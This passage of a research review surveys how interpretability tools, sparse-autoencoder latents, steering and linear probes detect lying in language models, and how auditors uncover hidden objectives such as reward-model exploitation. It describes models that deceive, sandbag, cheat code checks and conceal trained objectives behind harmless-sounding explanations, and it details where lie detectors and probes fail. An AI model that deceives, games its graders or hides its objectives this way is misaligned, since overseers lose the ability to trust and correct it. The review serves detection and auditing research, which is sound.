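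None of these labels concerns dishonesty. A response that carries out a trade probably names a security and a quantity, and a refusal probably doesn't, so the latents could separate the two groups by topic and format alone. The deception in the original experiment was hiding the illegal trade afterwards, not making it. The responses also seem to have come from the 70B model in both analyses. If so, the clusters in the 8B model reflect text it processed rather than a decision it made.

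DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work better for compliance in structured settings than for deception in adversarial social ones. But the two parts of the study differ in too many ways to support this:

| | Hidden-role game | Insider trading |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Lying about one's team | Carrying out a trade |
| Models | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 8B and 70B |
| Latents | Selected by label, mostly tested singly | All latents together |
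| Comparison | No honest speeches reported | Refusals |

The study still supports the narrower conclusion that inactive deception latents are weak evidence that a model is honest. It can't show whether broader or more specific concepts would have worked better, because the researchers never compared two vocabularies on the same lies. They could do so by collecting lies and honest statements from one model in one game, then trying to separate them with the deception-labelled latents, with an equal number of latents chosen by their activity, and with dictionaries of several sizes.

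### Detecting impostors

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) come closer to such a test in *Among Us*, a study of another hidden-role game. They had language models play a text version of the video game, in which a few impostors try to go unnoticed among the crewmates. They first selected latents using a dataset of factual questions with ready-made answers, to which they added an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They kept the latents whose activity differed most between the honest and dishonest examples. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) selects latents in much the same way, by how far their average activity shifts between truthful and deceptive instructions.

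Golechha and Garriga-Alonso then measured how well each latent distinguished impostors from crewmates:

| Label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Here a latent labelled with acts of deception did detect the deceptive players, so deception labels don't always fail. The "contexts" latent's AUROC of 0.182 means that it was usually more active for crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds when somebody analyses deception, which crewmates do whenever they discuss who the impostor is. If an auditor added the activity of these two latents into a single "deception" score, they would partly cancel out. Four other latents, all with labels about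 honesty or factual information, had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, perhaps because they were never active.

These values measure detection of a player's role, not of individual lies. An impostor's prompt states its role, and impostors sometimes tell the truth. *Telling FIBS* (2026) provides the missing control with data from the same game that separately record each player's role and whether each statement is true.

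### Why steering can fail

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to make Llama 3.3 70B more honest by steering with their best latents. Small changes had no visible effect, and large ones made the impostors hallucinate. This agrees with DeLeeuw and colleagues' result, but it doesn't mean the lying is impossible to steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the same model in the same game with an honesty direction that did not come from a dictionary, and the impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% or 20%, depending on the method.

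One possible explanation is that the researchers steered with the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. In Gemma 2, few latents scored highly on both. Latents in early layers mostly responded to input, and those in late layers mostly affected output. For example, a latent for the word "primary" had little effect until Arad and colleagues amplified it so strongly that the model kept repeating "school".

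When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering became two to three times as effective. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports much better steering when the labels come from labelled datasets instead of an explainer model. In both studies, prompting the model worked better than steering with latents. Labels based on the passages that activate a latent favour input features, so a search for "deception" may find latents that activate on text about deception but have little influence on whether the model lies.

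Several latents may also substitute for one another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied three latents in a small Qwen model with labels about philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three replaced much of the content with placeholder text, although none of the labels relates to recipes or tyres. A strict automatic check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 after equally strong distortions of the activations in random directions.

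If lying depends on several latents in this way, testing them one at a time would miss their combined effect. The three latents that together occasionally prevented lying in the snail and slug game may be an example. But the model also became incoherent, so it may have lost the ability to play, and the experiment did not include random directions of equal strength for comparison. Random directions can have a sizeable effect on their own. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), directions computed from examples of deception turned 86% to 97% of a small set of fabrications in Llama 3.1 70B into honest answers, but random directions did the same for 35%.

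### Deception latents that change behaviour

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that steering deception-labelled latents in Llama 3.3 70B had strong effects. They used Goodfire's dictionary too, and one of their latents was also labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". They steered only between −0.6 and +0.6, where they expected the model to remain stable. In each trial of the main experiment, they turned two to four latents about deception or role play up or down together.

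On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the latents turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. The score was higher with the latents turned down in 28 of 29 categories. The researchers also told the model to focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials with the latents turned down and 16% with them turned up.

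Steering these latents clearly changes the model's answers, but the latents may not represent what their labels describe. Berg and colleagues compare suppression with amplification and report no scores for the unsteered model or for unrelated latents. The low score of 0.20 could therefore mean that amplification damages answers in general. Repeating a misconception also isn't a lie if the model has learned it as a fact. Berg and colleagues take the answers about consciousness as a sign that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. This interpretation holds only if the latents track dishonesty, which neither the labels nor the TruthfulQA scores establish.

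In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a sparse list of latents, but it predicts the output of one block of the network from the block's input, so researchers can trace how latents in one layer contribute to those in later layers.

Lim and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it in varying terms to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted a response as deceptive if the model withheld the word. Starting from words like "private" and "hidden" in 100 such prompts, they traced connections between latents and kept the latents that changed the outcome when steered. This gave 112 "deception features".

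To turn a latent down, they subtracted five times its original activity, which left it at minus four times its original value. Doing this to the ten most common latents made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Turning the same latents up made it withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it. Two latents, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had most of the effect:

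| Change in response | These two latents | Average of other pairs from the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| From withholding to revealing the word | 100% | 45.8% |
| From revealing to withholding the word | 17.3% | 3.7% |

The comparison pairs came from the same list, which the researchers had limited to latents that changed the response when steered. The experiment therefore shows that these two latents matter more than others on the list, but it doesn't show how often an equally large change to unrelated latents would make the model reveal the word.

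The labels also suggest a different concept from the one in the paper's title. Only two of the 112 entries mention deception, and most refer to secrets, hiding or privacy. One latent appears three times, labelled "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality". An assistant that refuses to reveal a password is keeping a secret without lying, so the results are evidence about latents for secrecy.

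In Gemma, too, the secrecy latent was active during the game while the deception latents were mostly inactive. An auditor whose only concept was "deception" would count both a withheld password and a false claim about one's team as positive cases, so a good overall score could hide a failure to detect the lies.

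## One truth direction or several in lie detectors

An auditor who has examples of lies and honest answers can train a probe on them instead of searching a dictionary for latents labelled "deception". The examples determine how broad the concept is. A probe trained on false statements about cities might learn a direction for falsehood in general, for false geography, or for something else that accompanied the false statements in training. If a model has one general truth direction, an auditor could find it with easy examples and use it to catch unfamiliar lies. If it has a separate direction for each kind of truth, a detector that works well on facts could still miss a model that lies to please its user.

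### Evidence for and against a general direction

Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier group's truth classifiers failed on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined this failure at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other statements of that form. On statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

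A small formula shows how such a reversal can happen. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the probe's score is

s = aτ + bτp.

The score for affirmative sentences is (a + b)τ, where a is the general part and b is the part that depends on negation, so training on affirmative sentences alone cannot separate a from b. The score for negated sentences is (a − b)τ, which has the wrong sign whenever b is larger than a.

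Bürger and colleagues had identified two truth directions in a single layer, one general and one that depends on negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the relative importance of the two changes with depth. At layer 7, the negation-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the negation-dependent one. Two auditors who examined different layers of this model could therefore disagree about whether it has a general truth direction.

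### The instructed-honesty probe

A false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false, so a lie detector can't just check statements against a list of facts. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe that many later studies use as a baseline. They instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and inserted the same factual statement as its response in both cases. They trained a logistic regression on the activations to predict which instruction the model had received.

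In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't use whether the statement turned out to be true. At "The blue whale is the...", for example, the model hasn't yet said anything false. The probe is supposed to learn an intention to deceive, but its training labels record only an instruction.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, they found an error in how the published code set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the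 choice of threshold.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far truth probes transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They added two datasets of less typical lies.

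For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions to record its own answers. They then repeated each question with an invented biography of an expert who proposed an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the honest examples, the expert proposed the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

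For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five truth types | Sycophantic or inverted lying | about 0.55 |
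| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. An auditor who tested a detector on all five truth types could reasonably call it general, even though it would do barely better than chance on sycophantic lies.

The reversed verdict in the last row comes partly from the labels. If a probe learned only factual truth from the inverted data, it would learn it backwards and score 0 on ordinary statements, whereas a probe that learned whether the model meets the user's expectations should do well on them. The actual score of 0.28 is closer to what the factual-truth probe would get.

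One probe trained on all the data did well on every dataset, about as well as the best individual probes. So a general direction did exist, and transfer was poor because training on one kind of data had failed to find it. But the joint probe was trained on examples of both unusual kinds of lie, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. Its direction also can't represent only factual truth, because a true sentence counts as honest in one dataset and as a lie in another.

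Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give further evidence that a probe can miss a direction that transfers. They trained probes on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on one insider-trading test and 0.606 on sandbagging. These rose to 0.929 and 0.832 when they restricted the probe to about 15 of the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. They still trained the restricted probe only on role-play lies, but used labelled examples from each test to choose its directions.

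An auditor facing an unknown kind of lie has no examples of it. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe what each direction seemed to represent and rate how well it would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The directions that transferred tended to have more abstract descriptions, while those the ordinary probe relied on seemed to represent surface features of the role-play data. An abstract description was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which directions would transfer.

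### Comparing two truth directions

Azizian and colleagues found that truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that they have little in common. Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity is misleading here. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions at each layer, but the activations in these datasets vary mainly along fewer than 200 of them, so two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still give the same verdicts.

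They therefore weighted the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how these variations are related. For two probe directions w_A and w_B, the weighted cosine is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)].

If two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 100 and 1, the probe directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look almost opposite. Their cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the first dimension largely determines both probes' scores.

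Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates that data almost perfectly, another whose scores closely follow it will do well too. The measure cannot predict whether a detector will catch an unfamiliar kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on such lies. But it helps an auditor avoid concluding from a low ordinary cosine that a model has two unrelated concepts of truth.

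Training can also change how the directions relate to each other. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all except ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B, before chat training, and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between the directions may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test this explanation. In two Qwen models, the separation appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

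### Isolating general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used a procedure they call Stratified INLP to test whether general and specific directions coexist. It extends iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method from *Null It Out*. They first trained a probe on all the datasets together and removed its direction from the activations. They repeated this to obtain several general directions at right angles to one another, then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets. Finally, they trained probes separately on what remained of each dataset's activations.

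The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. The final, specific directions each worked well on their own dataset but were near chance on the others. They transferred poorly partly because the procedure had deliberately removed shared information. Their high accuracy on their own datasets is more informative, but a language model wrote most of the true and false statements, so some directions might detect quirks of its writing.

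The researchers then steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they subtracted the log-probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Steering with specific directions increased this difference by an average of 0.05, while steering with the general direction reduced it by 0.07. If the two answers had started out equally likely, the correct one would end up with about 51.2% of their combined probability after steering with specific directions and 48.3% after steering with the general one.

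The steering results favour specific directions for intervention, but the effects are small. The test also wasn't neutral, because all the questions were factual and most of the specific directions came from factual data. The general direction also included sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A test of whether the model resists a user's wrong answer might rank the directions differently. Steering mainly made the wrong answer less likely when the model already favoured the correct one, so it rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

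### Probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues changed the instruction in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe to target each of 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery. For concealment, the honest instruction was to be transparent about the basis for one's claims, and the dishonest one was to hide how one knows things or omit relevant context. The same factual statements followed the instructions for every type.

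They had first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction, facts, layer and token. The instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the facts for 2.5%. The wording of the concept therefore affected performance far more than the subject of the examples did.

They then tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Average without "known facts" |
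|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction | 0.689 | 0.724 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | – |
| Best deception type for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 | 0.808 |

The "known facts" dataset, in which models lie about world knowledge under pressure, contributed the largest gain. The generic probe scored 0.374 on it, which is worse than guessing. A probe for giving convenient but inaccurate answers under pressure scored 0.697.

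The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic as an estimate of what an auditor could achieve, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the probe. Suppose that 16 probes are useless, each with a true AUROC of 0.5. With n₁ honest and n₂ deceptive responses, the standard error of each measured AUROC is

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂)].

The smallest dataset had 27 responses of each kind, which gives a useless probe's AUROC a standard error of 0.08. The highest of 16 independent results lies about 1.77 standard errors above the average, so the best of 16 useless probes would seem to have an AUROC of 0.64 instead of 0.5. Selecting the best probe inflates the AUROC less when the probes are related or the dataset is larger. Selection can't explain the gain of 0.323 on "known facts", because it would add only about 0.07 on that dataset of about 200 responses.

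On every dataset, at least one targeted probe beat the generic one, but this is weak evidence. If all 17 probes were equally good, the best of the 16 targeted probes would still beat the generic one 94% of the time. A better check is to pick the best probe on half of a dataset and test it on the other half. The chosen probe was again the best in 45% of trials, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

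Even this check requires labelled lies of the kind the auditor wants to detect. Natarajan and colleagues therefore had a language model write a test set for each deception type, so they could match each probe to its type in advance. The matched probe beat the generic one on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked among the three best on 8, compared with about 3 expected from random ranking. This supports using a specific probe when an auditor knows what kind of lie to expect. But the test examples, like the training data, came from instructions to commit the named deception, so they probably resemble the training data more than lies in ordinary use would.

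The scores of the probes for the 16 types of deception fell into four groups. Within one group, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Many unrelated probes also scored high on several of the synthetic test sets. The vocabulary of 16 types therefore made finer distinctions than these probes could.

### Detecting compliance instead of lies

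Some of the failures may have little to do with breadth. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about faults in the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies correctly classified it as honest. The researchers suspect that the generic probe responded to the model's departure from its role.

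Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant normally says. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructed-honesty probe distinguished the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.862.

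But the instruction alone revealed which answers were false. The AUROC fell to 0.438 when the researchers placed both answers after the same character instruction, which the false answer followed and the true answer now went against.

Another test separated truth from compliance more directly. The model had to solve a simple sum and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, such as "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, such as "[11]". The instructed-honesty probe had an AUROC of 0.170, and seven of the eight existing probes they tested did worse than chance.

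They then trained a new linear probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. The training data included questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, so following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. The probe's AUROC was 0.976 when the same character instruction came before both answers, and it was perfect on the bracket test. The bracket result is unsurprising, since the researchers had designed the training data to remove this confusion. The character result is stronger evidence because the probe had not seen the characters in training. The probe used only one direction and learned it from a few kinds of fact, so the earlier probes' failures can be explained without a separate truth direction for each character.

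The two studies also define a lie in opposite ways. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's false claims as lies, while Ying and colleagues count even a true statement as a lie if it was made under an instruction to be dishonest. A detector of factual falsehood would pass the first test and fail the second, whether its training examples were broad or narrow. An auditor has to decide which definition applies before comparing scores.

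A shared format can also make a probe seem more general than it is. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and it detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0. All the lies used the same role-play template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template.

### Lies by type and by origin

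Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, varied the lies themselves. They added fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three to a standard training set, then tested linear probes on other kinds of lie in Mistral Small 3.1. The most successful training data depended on the test and, in two cases, on the layer:

| Test | Best added lies, earlier layer | Best added lies, later layer |
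|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false claim about itself | Exaggerations | Fabrications |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | None | None |
| Giving wrong answers in harmful contexts | Fabrications | Omissions |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | Omissions | Omissions |

The mixture was never the best choice. Ying and colleagues succeeded with joint training, but their probe had trained on every kind of lie in the test, whereas Moustafa and colleagues tested on lies from different settings. The mixture also split 1,000 added examples among three types, so it contained fewer of each. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

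Most of Moustafa and colleagues' probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on denials of hazardous knowledge. Reversing the ranking would give 0.81 to 0.88, but an auditor without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse it. A probe trained on part of the same test data reached about 0.95, so the information was available. The researchers suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way from a denial under safety pressure. Alternatively, the probes may have partly tracked compliance, since the model may have learned to deny such knowledge in safety training.

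In Gemma 2 27B, a linear probe did about equally well on ordinary activations and on 131,072 SAE latents, differing by at most 0.05 in AUROC. Its highest score was only 0.67, so this mostly shows that two weak detectors performed alike. Probes trained within each test dataset also performed similarly on both, which suggests that the latents preserved most of the relevant information. Because the comparison used one dictionary size, it doesn't show whether broader or narrower latents would help.

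Luikham divided lies by origin as well as type, comparing lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. At one layer, the directions for instructed and spontaneous lies overlapped considerably but were not the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with 0.01 expected by chance.

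A probe that only distinguished deceptive from honest responses transferred well. Trained on spontaneous lies, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest responses) of 98.0% on instructed ones. In the other direction, the best result was 89.3%. Probes that also had to name the type of lie were much less reliable when trained on instructions:

| Training and test data | Fabrications identified | Omissions identified | Honest responses identified |
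|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous lies, tested on instructed ones | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Instructed lies, tested on spontaneous ones | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

In this case the coarser concept transferred better. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the best general deception probe was trained on the end of the prompt and the type-specific probes on the response. Still, the result is a reason to keep a general score even when the audit also reports types, because a type-specific probe may classify a different type of lie as honest.

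### Choosing a level for detection and steering

The strongest recent results for detection come from probes with varied training data. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of examples. It restricted its concept to statements a model represents as false, excluding misleading statements that are true. The concept is therefore narrower, but the training data cover many more situations in which a model might lie.

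In five of six models, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on false answers to politically sensitive questions. They also detected most of the hidden goals that researchers had trained models to deny, although a simple measure of the model's tendency to admit the lie did about as well. The study changed the variety and amount of training data, and some of its probes combined many layers and tokens. The results therefore support training detectors on broad data, but they don't show that a model has a single truth direction.

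Varying the instructions alone seems to help less. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data from Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 84% to 81%. With the original data, the instructed-honesty probe's accuracy fell from 85% on prompted lies to 52% on models that had learned to lie in training. Its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Part of the failure therefore came from a threshold that no longer suited the model, and a broader or narrower concept would not necessarily fix that.

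On this evidence, the best starting point for detection is a broad probe trained on many kinds of lie, using data where lying doesn't coincide with following instructions. The auditor should report the probe's results separately for each kind of lie, since an average score could hide a reversed ranking on one of them, much as an average over explicit abuse can hide a weakness on implicit abuse. A specific probe is worth adding if the auditor expects a particular kind of lie and can test the probe on fresh examples of it.

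The evidence on steering somewhat favours specific directions, but it comes mainly from the small effects that Ying and colleagues found on factual questions. Luikham's directions for fabrication and omission also changed the model's behaviour, but that study didn't compare them with a general deception direction. Its directions steered best when computed at the last token of the prompt, yet a probe trained and tested there on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of only 53%. Probes worked much better on the response itself. An auditor who wants to steer a model should therefore choose the direction by its effect on the model's answers, even if another direction detects lies more accurately.

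## Hidden goals described as single habits or as one objective

An auditor can compare a suspected lie with the facts, but can only infer a goal from how a model behaves across many situations. The same behaviour may fit both a narrow and a broad description. Suppose a model adds chocolate to recipes, writes whole numbers with needless decimals and ends its answers with film recommendations. One auditor might report three odd habits, while another might report a single aim, such as scoring well with an automated grader that rewards all three. Both reports fit the behaviour seen so far, but only the second predicts that the model will also do other things the grader rewards, including ones nobody has tested yet.

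A few new situations can separate the two descriptions. Take five further habits that the grader would like but the model has never practised. Suppose a model with the general aim shows each of them with a probability of 60%, and a model that learned only the first three habits shows each with a probability of 10%. If the auditor observes exactly four of the five, the probability of that result is

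- 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.26 for the general aim
- 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045 for the separate habits

The result is 576 times as likely under the general aim. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the five habits are independent. The auditor also has to know which new habits the aim implies, which is easy only for researchers who planted the aim.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

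Researchers train many language models partly with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's ratings how to score answers. A language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit such errors and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and described both versions.

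Training began with synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and penalise health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. An auditor who noticed only that the model adds chocolate to recipes would probably consider it eccentric. But if the model's general aim is to get high scores from reward models, it might also do something more dangerous, such as leaving out "see a doctor" when a user describes the symptoms of a stroke.

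The next stage taught the model to act on the documents. Marks and colleagues used example answers and reinforcement learning, while the replication used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A classifier gave each answer one point for every listed error the answer exploited. For each prompt, the researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones.

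Both groups held back five errors from this stage. In the replication, the researchers removed every example that their classifiers linked to one of the five, so the model had read about these errors but had not practised exploiting them. After DPO, it exploited both the practised and the held-out errors more often than before. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model only on the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practised errors more often but the held-out ones less often. A list of practised habits would describe the two models similarly, except for how strong the habits were, and would not show that the models respond differently to the held-out errors.

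Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues suspect that imperfect filtering caused part of this difference. Filtering may have missed some examples where a held-out error was relevant but the answer did not exploit it, and fine-tuning on these would have taught the model to avoid those errors. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuned model learned separate habits.

The DPO result also fits a description of intermediate breadth, in which the model does whatever the invented study lists but has no general tendency to please reward models. To test this, the researchers put new errors into the prompt. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a preference, such as for bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. The article attributed the preference to a reward model or, for comparison, to someone such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician.

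| Description | Practised errors | Held-out errors from the documents | New errors in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | Exploits | Doesn't exploit | Doesn't exploit |
| Follows the invented study | Exploits | Exploits | Doesn't exploit |
| Tries to please reward models | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits |
| Observed in the Llama replication | Exploits | Exploits | Small, uncertain increase |

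The Llama replication followed reward models' preferences only slightly more than other people's, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general aim is therefore stronger in the original model, while the intermediate description fits the Llama replication about as well as a general aim does.

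EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly used held-out cases in programming, fine-tuning models on some ways of cheating automated code checks and testing them on others. Qwen models cheated more on the held-out checks only when explicitly instructed to cheat, whereas GPT-OSS models did so with or without that instruction. The Qwen models seem to have learned how to cheat in general without acquiring a general tendency to do it. "Cheats on code checks" would be too broad a description of them unless the auditor added "when explicitly instructed to."

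### Finding the objective behind the habits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues) reports that three of the four teams detected the hidden reward-hacking objective. These teams identified the broad objective, which they would not have done by reporting only a single habit, such as chocolate in recipes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teams used SAEs to find the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

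Marks and colleagues also obtained information about the reward-model errors without looking inside the model. Something about the errors appeared in 1.2% of samples when they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Neither method worked on the Llama replication after its final stage of training, which taught it to conceal the objective.

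That last stage, the concealment training, also changed the level at which the Llama model explained its behavior. In one conversation, a user asked why it had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds, and why it had added film recommendations. Before that training, the model attributed both choices to errors in reward models. Afterwards, it called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful" and gave a separate, harmless reason for the films. An auditor who believed the later explanations would record two unrelated habits.

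Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then looked for a common cause in the activations, using a ready-made dictionary for Llama. For each latent, they added up its activity at the start of the assistant's turn across all their DPO prompts, and they examined the 20 most active. One was active where the model cited a country's population in brackets, used needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study.

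This supports the view that the habits share a mechanism. But in the original Llama model, the same latent was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label written for that model would see something like "technical content", which suggests neither the habits nor the aim. The researchers give examples of the latent accompanying an exploited error but don't count how often this happened, and they did not steer with the latent. They also did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether it would have helped a team.

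With a fixed dictionary, an auditor can only use concepts as broad or as narrow as the dictionary's latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with free text. One language model describes an activation in words, a second reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. A description can therefore mention a single number or a general aim. Even without access to the training data of the model from Marks and colleagues, AI agents with this tool found the root cause of that model's misbehaviour more often than agents with the baseline tools.

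The free descriptions usually get the theme right but sometimes include false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. An auditor could therefore trust "this concerns how the answer will be graded" more than a claim about a specific grading rule, and should check the specific claim by other means.

### Fourteen planted behaviours

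One hidden objective is too few to compare auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting 14 behaviours in four versions each. They taught each behaviour through either transcripts that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by fine-tuning it on answers that conceal the behaviour or by using KTO, which also penalises confessions.

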